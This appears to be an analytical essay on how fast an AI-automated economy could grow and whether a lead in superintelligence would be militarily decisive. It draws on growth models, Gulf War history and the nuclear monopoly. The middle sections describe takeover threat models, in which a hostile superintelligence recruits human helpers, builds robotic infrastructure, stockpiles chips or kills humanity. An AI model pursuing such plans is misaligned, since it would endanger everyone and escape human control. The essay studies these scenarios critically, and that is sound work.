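Here $x$ lists the yearly output of every industry, $Ax$ is the materials and energy the industries use up, and $Kx$ is the stock of equipment and buildings they need. Each year a fraction $\delta$ of that stock wears out, and the stock grows at rate $g$. All the steel, for example, goes into making other products, replacing worn-out stock or adding new stock, and nothing is left for people to consume.

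With only one industry, this reduces to $g = (1-a)/k - \delta$. Suppose a machine industry uses up half its output as materials (a = 0.5), needs $0.75 of machines for each $1 of yearly output (k = 0.75), and loses 7% of its machines a year (δ = 0.07). It can then grow at a rate of about 0.6 a year and double in 14 months. Binder's calculation does the same for hundreds of industries at once.

He assumes that AI can do all human work, by running on chips or by controlling robots that cost about $30,000 each, but that there is no other new technology. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first of his more technical posts, gives results for several cases, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lets production methods change to suit robots.

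| Assumptions | Output doubles in about |
|---|---|
| Free labour, factories running their present hours | 14 months |
| Robots and chips at their expected cost, present hours | 15 months |
| The same, with factories running nearly nonstop | 11 months |
| Robots and chips ten times as expensive, present hours | just over 2 years |
| Half of output goes to people instead of growth | 20 months |
| Production methods adapted to robots | 4 to 8 months |

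The first two rows are almost the same, so in this model even free robots would hardly speed up growth. Growth depends mainly on how fast factories, machines and power stations can produce more of themselves. This also weakens Lee's objection about repairs, because robots are a small part of the total equipment, and replacing them ten times as often would be roughly like paying ten times as much for them.

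Growth would begin more slowly than the table suggests. The United States makes a lot of consumer goods and services but few machine tools, so it would first have to expand the industries that make machinery. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* uses energy production as a measure of the whole economy and finds that it would double in about four years and again in about two more. The number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. These periods start when AI can do every job, which may be a long way off.

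The same post has a simpler calculation in which investors set up a fully automated sector and keep adding to it. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of national output every year, and in about twelve years if they invest 0.1%. A small or poor country that could automate completely might therefore be only several years behind a large one, provided it could buy or make everything the new sector needed.

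### Objections to fast growth

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) also concludes that machines able to make more machines would greatly raise the growth rate, even if nobody automated research. Most of the disagreement is about whether machines could do everything.

The economists Jones and Tonetti model production as a set of essential tasks, so the slowest ones limit total output no matter how much of the others gets done. In one simple version, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law. If machines did 19 out of 20 tasks in unlimited quantities and the last stayed as it was, output could rise at most twentyfold. Binder answers that everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the last one, so output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again, and by then somebody would probably have automated that task too. This works for a task like carrying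 boxes, but less well for one that takes ten years to learn or has to be done in a particular mine.

Chip production could also be a bottleneck. A commenter under Binder's first post thought that doubling the output of advanced chips every year might be too hard, because the industry is so complex and its plants take so long to build. Binder doubted this, since chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs. But he admitted that he hadn't looked into it in detail and that the problem might not be visible in his tables if chips were grouped into a larger industry. This seems to be a weakness of the method, because a table with 402 industries can't show that a critical machine comes from a single factory.

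In their review of the arguments about explosive growth, Erdil and Besiroglu also discuss inputs in fixed supply, such as land. Binder finds that most minerals would last through several doublings of the economy, because mining is only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Oil would run short once the economy had grown severalfold. If countries also decided against burning more coal and gas, they would need solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, and the economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

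Another commenter asked who would want all this output, since people don't need a new car every other day. One reply was that states could use it in an arms race, which has no natural limit. This kind of growth may therefore be more likely in weapons and the industries that supply them than in consumer goods. But the model doesn't predict that governments would choose it, and regulation or public opposition could slow it down. In July 2026, for example, the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid robots on security grounds, even though Chinese companies make most of the world's supply.

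Forecasts from the robot industry are much lower. An ninh Thủ đô reports that Smart Analytics Global expects shipments of about 500,000 humanoids in 2030. Binder cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 5 to 15 million a year would be plausible by then if demand suddenly surged. Both could be right, because the first figure is a guess about sales and the second about possible production. Demand could surge if AI became good enough to make the robots useful.

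### A few assistants and a laboratory

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a superintelligence would have to wait for any of this. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they write that it might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. They think helpers would be easy to find, and mention a language model that accidentally caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. They add that a superintelligence could also use robots, and that the longer AI takes to become that capable, the more robots will be available.

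A very capable AI could plausibly find a few helpers. Whether they would be enough depends on what they had to make. In the Ginkgo project, a few people prepare the ingredients and load the machines, which gives some idea of the work needed to make something an ordinary laboratory can produce. Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario would need a shortcut through biology or nanotechnology to get machinery that could replace the rest of industry, and it is unclear how many trials that would take. Cotra can also imagine a superintelligence directing people and robots in a laboratory until they produce tiny self-copying machines, and she doesn't think anyone can set the probability very low. Lee thinks this might take decades.

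The assistants would also depend on the millions of people who make and deliver the electricity, clean water, purified chemicals, plastic tubes and instruments their laboratory would need. As long as the economy keeps running, an AI can buy these things cheaply, and its helpers may not notice how much they rely on them. An AI whose plan would end the economy has to replace all those suppliers first.

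AI Impacts, a research group, argues against the idea that a hostile AI would kill everyone without warning, because doing so would also destroy the AI. People run the power stations, make the spare parts and build the chips that it needs. A chip in a data centre lasts about five to seven years, and the factories that make replacements depend on a few specialised suppliers in different parts of the world and on skills that engineers pass on at work. The group argues that a superintelligence might be able to learn all this but couldn't be sure without trying, and that people would find it much easier to notice an AI practising how to run a chip factory than to tell whether it was lying about its aims.

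The argument applies only to an AI that cares about its own future, as AI Impacts acknowledges. A commenter under the post also objects that it assumes the AI wouldn't try to get around each difficulty. An AI could store spare chips, for example, or run on fewer of them at a time. It would still have to restart chip production before its supply wore out. If a million working robots and a power supply survived, and the robots could double every year, there would be 64 million of them after six years. That might be enough to restart production, or the effort might fail because nobody had taught the robots to make one chemical. Keeping the electricity on would be more urgent, since a grid without operators or repair crews probably wouldn't last long.

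In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin argues that an AI could destroy humanity and itself without any robots, or rule over people and have them do the work. To rule a world without people, it would need robotic infrastructure that could run independently, and he thinks this would have to grow to about the size of the world economy. He considers nanotechnology the easiest way to build it, but thinks ordinary robots could also do it, with chip factories as the main difficulty. Infrastructure that large would be hard to hide, and people could attack it during construction.

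### One weapon or a whole economy

A superintelligence would need much less automation to make a weapon than to survive without people. A drone factory needs motors, batteries, chips and airframes. If it can buy the first three, its machines only have to make the airframes and assemble the drones, which is fairly ordinary automation. The factory may still need a few technicians and a lorry driver. To do without people altogether, the superintelligence would need the whole supply chain, down to the machines that draw the copper wire for the motors.

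An automated weapons plant could therefore come many years before self-sufficient AI, and Lee's doubts about self-sufficient AI are little evidence against such a plant. A government wouldn't usually mind employing the technicians and the driver. It might even prefer to keep them, because they could stop the plant if something went wrong. It would use robots to gain volume and secrecy, and a factory that is 99% automated already provides most of both.

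With a stockpile, a system that needed people to make its weapons might not need them to use those weapons. If it had 100,000 drones in a warehouse and enough fuel and spare parts for a month, it could fight for that month without suppliers. It would have to win within that time or get people to go back to work for it.

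## How large a research lead would decide a conflict?

Whether a warehouse of drones could win a war in a month would depend on how far ahead of the enemy's weapons they were. Writers on superintelligence often measure such a lead in years of ordinary progress, meaning the time that human researchers would have needed to get equally far. If research runs $s$ times faster than usual, and a rival reaches the same point $L$ years later, the lead in ordinary years is

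$$s \times L$$

Six months at ten times the usual speed comes to five years, and at thirty times the usual speed to fifteen.

| Calendar lead | Research 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 30 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 15 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| 3 years | 6 years | 30 years | 90 years |

The formula slightly overstates the lead of a state that gets the AI first. During the six months before its rival gets one, the rival's scientists make half a year of ordinary progress, so at tenfold speed the gap is four and a half years rather than five. The uncertainty about $s$ matters much more. Its value could be very high for software and low for anything that needs long tests, so a state might be fifteen years ahead in code-breaking and only one year ahead in submarines.

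### Designs and deliveries

Suppose country A gets a superintelligence in January and country B gets an equally good one in July. Each does research at ten times the usual speed, and each then needs three years to test a new missile, build a factory for it and deliver the first batch. By July, A has a design nearly five years better than anything B has. But B will match that design by about the end of the year, so its missiles will reach its troops only six months after A's. Faster research makes A's missile better but doesn't lengthen the time when only A has it. If A's factory makes 100 missiles a month, A will have about 600 when B's first ones arrive.

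A could stay ahead by introducing a newer missile every few months, always half a year before B, but it would still have only a few months' production of the newest model at any time. A would gain more by building faster. If it needed one year instead of three, and B still needed three, A would be the only side with the missile for two and a half years. Until the first delivery, A has only drawings and a building site that B's satellites can probably see.

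In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) look at the delay from the defender's side. They imagine that from 2030, AI speeds up the science of detecting submarines tenfold. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last of them first goes to sea, the science would be fifty years beyond the level planners had expected at the end of that submarine's service. Someone would still have to build the detectors and spread them over an ocean. But submarines take so long to build and stay in service for so long that their designers can't wait to see what happens.

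Pruet and colleagues also interviewed Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who thinks AI's effect on armed forces will depend mostly on how well they absorb it. He compares armed forces to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

### What won the Gulf War

Aschenbrenner's chief example of a decisive technological lead is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. In *Situational Awareness* he puts the coalition's lead at 20 to 30 years. The coalition had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better reconnaissance, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

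Histories of the war broadly support his account of the losses. About half of the 292 died from accidents or other causes unrelated to the enemy, so the fighting was even more one-sided than he suggests. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, a 1993 study for the US Air Force, puts Iraq's losses at around 20,000 dead and about 2,600 tanks, near or below the bottom of his range.

Aschenbrenner is less accurate about the size of the armies. He writes that the coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers, and that an attacker normally needs three to five times as many troops as an entrenched defender. Iraq had a huge army on paper, but the survey estimates that only about 336,000 of its troops were in and around Kuwait when the bombing began, and little more than 200,000 when the ground war started, mainly because of desertion. The coalition had about 700,000 troops in the region, roughly three for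 every Iraqi soldier they faced.

The 100-hour ground war also followed 38 days of air attack. The bombing destroyed a large share of Iraq's tanks and guns and cut off food and water, and many of the deserters left because of it. Technology explains some of this, since stealth and electronic jamming helped the coalition get past Iraq's air defences. But fewer than one in ten of the bombs were guided, and the coalition also needed enough aircraft, crews, bases and fuel to keep bombing for five weeks.

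The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that better technology could not by itself account for such low losses in the 1991 Gulf War. US Marines attacked with older tanks that lacked modern night sights, and they lost hardly any. In American exercises, a skilled opposing force with simulated Soviet equipment regularly beat units that had the newest tanks. The Iraqis made basic mistakes. In one of the largest tank battles, Republican Guard crews had piled up sand in front of their tanks instead of digging them in, and their outposts gave no warning of the attack. Simulations of the battle produced far heavier American losses if the Iraqis avoided these mistakes, and also if the Americans lacked their best equipment. Biddle concluded that an army that makes mistakes suffers very heavily against modern weapons. If he is right, the same technological lead would have helped much less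 against a competent army.

The coalition's lead is hard to measure in years. Iraq's best tank, the Soviet T-72, entered service only about seven years before the American M1, though many of its other tanks were 1950s designs. The coalition's soldiers also already had their equipment. American factories had been making M1s for more than ten years, and crews had spent years training in them.

A state with a new superintelligence would start with none of this. Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, a little over ten times the usual speed. At that rate, a one-year lead gives only about ten years of progress, and matching even the nominal technology gap in the Gulf War would take a lead of two or three years. He expects robot factories to supply the weapons, so the comparison depends on how soon those factories exist.

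### Could a small group overmatch an army?

Tom Davidson argues that a much smaller organisation might get ahead of armed forces that are slow to buy new technology, in a short post titled *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*. Suppose technology advances thirty times faster than it has recently, and the armed forces take three years to buy anything new. Their equipment would then be 90 years out of date, which he rounds up to 100. Even a one-year delay would leave them 30 years behind. The United States spends about $1 trillion a year on its armed forces, and Davidson suggests that a group with weapons 30 to 100 years more advanced could defeat them for a hundredth of that, or $10 billion. The group might be a private company, or a faction within the government that bypasses the normal rules.

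The argument assumes that the group itself can go from design to finished weapons almost instantly. If it takes $D_g$ years and the army takes $D_a$, the group's lead is

$$s \times (D_a - D_g)$$

With thirtyfold progress and a three-year delay for the army, a group that needs two years to test and build its weapons is 30 years ahead instead of 90, and a group that needs three years has no lead. Davidson is surely right that some of the army's delay is paperwork, which a company could avoid. But a company also has to wait for tests and construction, and it may have fewer factories and test ranges.

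Ten billion dollars is also less than the United States paid for its newest aircraft carrier. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War why numbers count for so much when every unit on one side can fire at every unit on the other. A larger force fires more shots, and it also has more units for the enemy to shoot at, so each of its units survives longer. In his model, a force of $N$ units, each of quality $q$, has a fighting strength of

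$$qN^2$$

Under Lanchester's square law, a group with a hundredth as many units as the army would need each unit to be 10,000 times as effective as one of the army's to match it. Real battles seldom meet the law's assumptions, and in a series of duels a hundredfold advantage would be enough. A group attempting a coup would also try to avoid fighting the whole army. Still, it is far from obvious that even 90 years of progress gives a hundredfold advantage per dollar, since many advances make weapons more expensive as well as better.

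Secrecy may be harder still. The group would have to order materials, hire or automate a workforce, and test weapons nobody had seen before, without alerting a government with far more police and soldiers. A faction inside the government might manage this better than a company, because it could pass the work off as an official secret programme. As remedies, Davidson suggests closer monitoring, slowing technological progress until armed forces can keep up, or automating procurement so that they can buy faster. He recognises that the last idea will seem strange to people who want armies to adopt AI more slowly.

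Armies can already get new weapons quickly in an emergency. During the Gulf War, American engineers made a new bomb for attacking deep bunkers out of surplus gun barrels, and aircraft dropped the first two about a month after work began. That bomb was simple and made largely from existing parts, but a government that discovered a private army with futuristic weapons would presumably also skip its usual three-year procedure.

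### Four times the production

A lead in AI could also become a lead in quantity. Binder, whose model of a fully automated economy has output doubling about once a year, points out that a two-year head start would then mean four times the production. In general, if output doubles every $T$ years, a head start of $L$ years multiplies it by

$$2^{L/T}$$

The advantage would be smaller at first, when Binder expects slower growth. If the first doubling took four years, a two-year head start would multiply output by only about 1.4. A rival that began with twice as many factories would still produce more.

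In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union built about three times as many aircraft as Germany, Japan and Italy between 1942 and 1944. By Lanchester's formula, this should have made them nine times as strong in the air, yet the war went on until 1945. New aircraft took time to reach the front, crews needed training, and neither side ever had all its forces in one battle. A state with a fourfold advantage would probably win a long war against an otherwise similar state, but it might not win quickly, and the advantage would take years to build up.

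### Learning to use the new weapons

Armed forces also have to reorganise around a new technology, which can take longer than making it. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) compare AI with electricity as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, finds uses almost everywhere, and brings its full benefit only when other technologies change too. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The main gains came later, after they rearranged their factories to give each machine its own motor. Electricity first played a notable part in war between 1914 and 1918, more than 40 years after the dynamo of 1871, and armies and navies kept finding uses for it for decades.

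Ding and Dafoe argue that slow adoption favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry, so it doesn't necessarily help the side that is behind. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to make full use of the technology. Russia took until 1930 to generate as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. On this view, a state with both a lead in AI and a large industrial base would be slow to gain a military advantage but could then keep it for a long time.

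Binder thinks AI would spread faster than earlier machines, more like the arrival of skilled workers than that of cars or trains. A skilled newcomer can start work in an existing factory, while a car needs roads and petrol stations. A superintelligence could also plan the reorganisation, which factory owners had to work out by trial and error. Generals would still have to agree to it, and some would have to give up their own commands.

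### How an enemy adapts

Weisiger argues that a competent enemy would reduce the value of any lead by changing how it fights. An army that always does the best thing is predictable, so commanders deliberately vary their choices. Suppose a convoy can take one of two roads, and the enemy has enough troops to ambush only one. If the commander tosses a coin, the enemy will guess right half the time, however intelligent it is. A superintelligence could do better only by getting more information or more troops. Weisiger also argues that Germany's plan for defeating France in 1940 was brilliant but risky, because the French and British could have cut off the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AI might have found the best available plan, but that plan could still have failed.

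New weapons also provoke countermeasures. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with electronic jamming and plain netting. Weisiger writes that advanced armies have so much firepower that no system would survive for long in a war between them, and that the rate of resupply would limit even a military that used AI very well. If a side builds 10,000 drones a month and loses half its stock each month, the stock settles at about 20,000. A better design that cut losses to a quarter would double this to 40,000, and so would doubling production. If the enemy learned to shoot down the new design, the gain from the design would disappear, but the gain from higher production would remain.

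Weisiger expects AI to help most against armies that are unprepared for modern war, and much less against an advanced army that doesn't use AI. This is close to Biddle's conclusion about the Gulf War. But Weisiger is writing about the first state to use AI of roughly human ability or somewhat better. He would have less reason to expect successful countermeasures if the enemy needed years to develop each one and faced a new weapon every month.

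Winning battles may not settle a conflict either. The United States had more than enough military power to defeat the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq, but Weisiger notes that it couldn't impose the political systems it wanted. An occupier with robot soldiers could stay much longer with less harm to its own people, but this wouldn't make the local population support it more.

### Copying the leader

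A rival might also catch up before the lead became large enough to matter. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that any single improvement in AI would let its owner dominate everyone else. If progress is fairly continuous, a state whose AI is at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15, but not one at level 29. It would have to get many levels ahead while its rivals tried to stop it. They could train their own models on the leading model's answers, or steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies' security is generally at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, and that only level 5 would keep out the most capable states.

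Theft limits the lead in calendar time, however fast the research goes. If a rival steals the model two months after it is finished, the lead is two months, which at tenfold research speed equals 20 months of ordinary progress. The rival would also need enough computers to run the model. Even without theft, it could use freely available models, which are only months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge, however, that if each AI system designs a much better successor, even a short lead could grow too fast for anyone to catch up.

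A single breakthrough could also matter more than the general level of technology. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American policy research organisation, put the sudden emergence of "wonder weapons" first among five security problems that human-level AI might cause. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. Software is a good example because it needs no factory, so its owner could use it almost at once. It is much harder to think of a physical weapon that would appear as suddenly.

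### Sabotage before the lead pays off

States might also attack a rival's AI project rather than wait for the weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state appeared close to dominance, its rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that data centres are hard to protect, because building them underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Since every state would know this, they argue, none would try for dominance.

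A lead in weapon designs alone could endanger its owner in this situation. It would alarm rivals as soon as they heard of it, but it would not protect the owner until the weapons arrived. In the example of countries A and B, B would have about three years to act.

The threat to attack a rival's AI project may not be very credible. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless computer project. It is also unclear whether cyberattacks alone could stop such a project. But they think a state might risk war if it could see an intelligence explosion under way on the other side, as the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

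Pruet and colleagues argue that the weaker side loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI's military benefits appear gradually, but that attacking early looks more attractive if a small lead could suddenly become decisive. A government that exaggerates what its AI will soon be able to do could therefore provoke an attack.

### Nuclear deterrence

Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of a couple of years could be decisive even against a state with nuclear weapons. He expects better sensors, drones and missile defences to let the leader destroy or block a rival's nuclear forces. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as one of two possible levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could defeat its rivals in most other ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it would no longer have to. They compare the second kind of state to the Spanish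 conquistadors facing the Aztecs. (The Spanish also had tens of thousands of local allies and an epidemic of smallpox on their side, so this comparison has some of the same problems as the Gulf War.)

The political scientist James Fearon thinks a strategic monopoly is very unlikely. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country could not have resisted a determined great power without a strong ally. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it fairly safe from invasion, despite American superiority in every other kind of weapon. Fearon argues that an attacker would have to get an enormous number of things right on the first attempt, with no realistic way to test the plan, and that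 even a state without advanced AI could respond by hiding, moving or adding to its weapons.

The arithmetic favours him. If a state has 200 warheads, and the attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one independently, the chance of stopping them all is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

On average, two would get through. The attacker's chances would be much better if one method disabled the whole force at once, and much worse if one hidden mistake affected every part of the plan. A government that cared about its cities would want to be almost certain of success before attacking, and nobody knows how many years of research that would take.

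Fearon complains that the discussion becomes pointless if people may credit AI with any ability that physics allows. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it gives no reason to expect that a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power within any particular time. Fearon also allows that advanced AI might weaken today's nuclear forces. States would then build more weapons or new kinds, and the arms race would be dangerous.

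Even if he is right about the weapons, a government that wrongly believed it was about to lose its deterrent might attack first. In the same volume, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do.

### What the nuclear monopoly bought

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949. This monopoly is probably the best historical test of how much a lead in a new kind of weapon helps a country. In August 1945 the bomb helped end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much the Soviet attack on Japanese forces in the same week contributed.

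After the Second World War, the American lead in atomic weapons gave the United States surprisingly little leverage over the Soviet Union. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with, but they conceded almost nothing. Over the next four years Moscow rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, helped communists take power across Eastern Europe, and blockaded the western part of Berlin. During the blockade the United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but they couldn't carry atomic bombs. An airlift of food and coal kept the city going until Stalin lifted the blockade.

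Slow production was one of the reasons. The American stockpile had 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 a year later, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 at the end of 1948. In April 1947 President Truman learned that none of the bombs was assembled and ready for use. Even in 1948 only about 30 aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would not stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. So for most of the four years, the United States had a clear scientific lead but too few weapons to decide a war.

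American leaders were also unwilling to use the bomb to keep their monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, a philosopher usually known for his pacifism, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, but the government never adopted the idea. The blogger pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if its owner has the political will to use it, and would presumably say that the United States never had a decisive advantage. American officials also misjudged how long the monopoly would last. In 1949, American intelligence thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953.

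The American nuclear monopoly may have had less visible benefits. Stalin didn't shoot down the aircraft supplying Berlin, and he might have been bolder if the United States had had no bomb. The monopoly also let the Americans feel safe enough to reduce their armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to under 2 million in 1947. Still, the four years of monopoly give some support to Weisiger, who thinks it an open question whether even a reliable nuclear monopoly would help a state win everyday disputes.

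A state with a superintelligence could gain more from its lead than the United States gained from its nuclear monopoly. It might have automated factories that could turn a new design into thousands of weapons, while the Americans took three years to make 50 bombs. Its leaders, or the system itself, might also have fewer scruples. And its lead might last longer. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly by building one kind of bomb, but a state whose AI kept inventing weapons might have a new one by the time a rival had copied the first.
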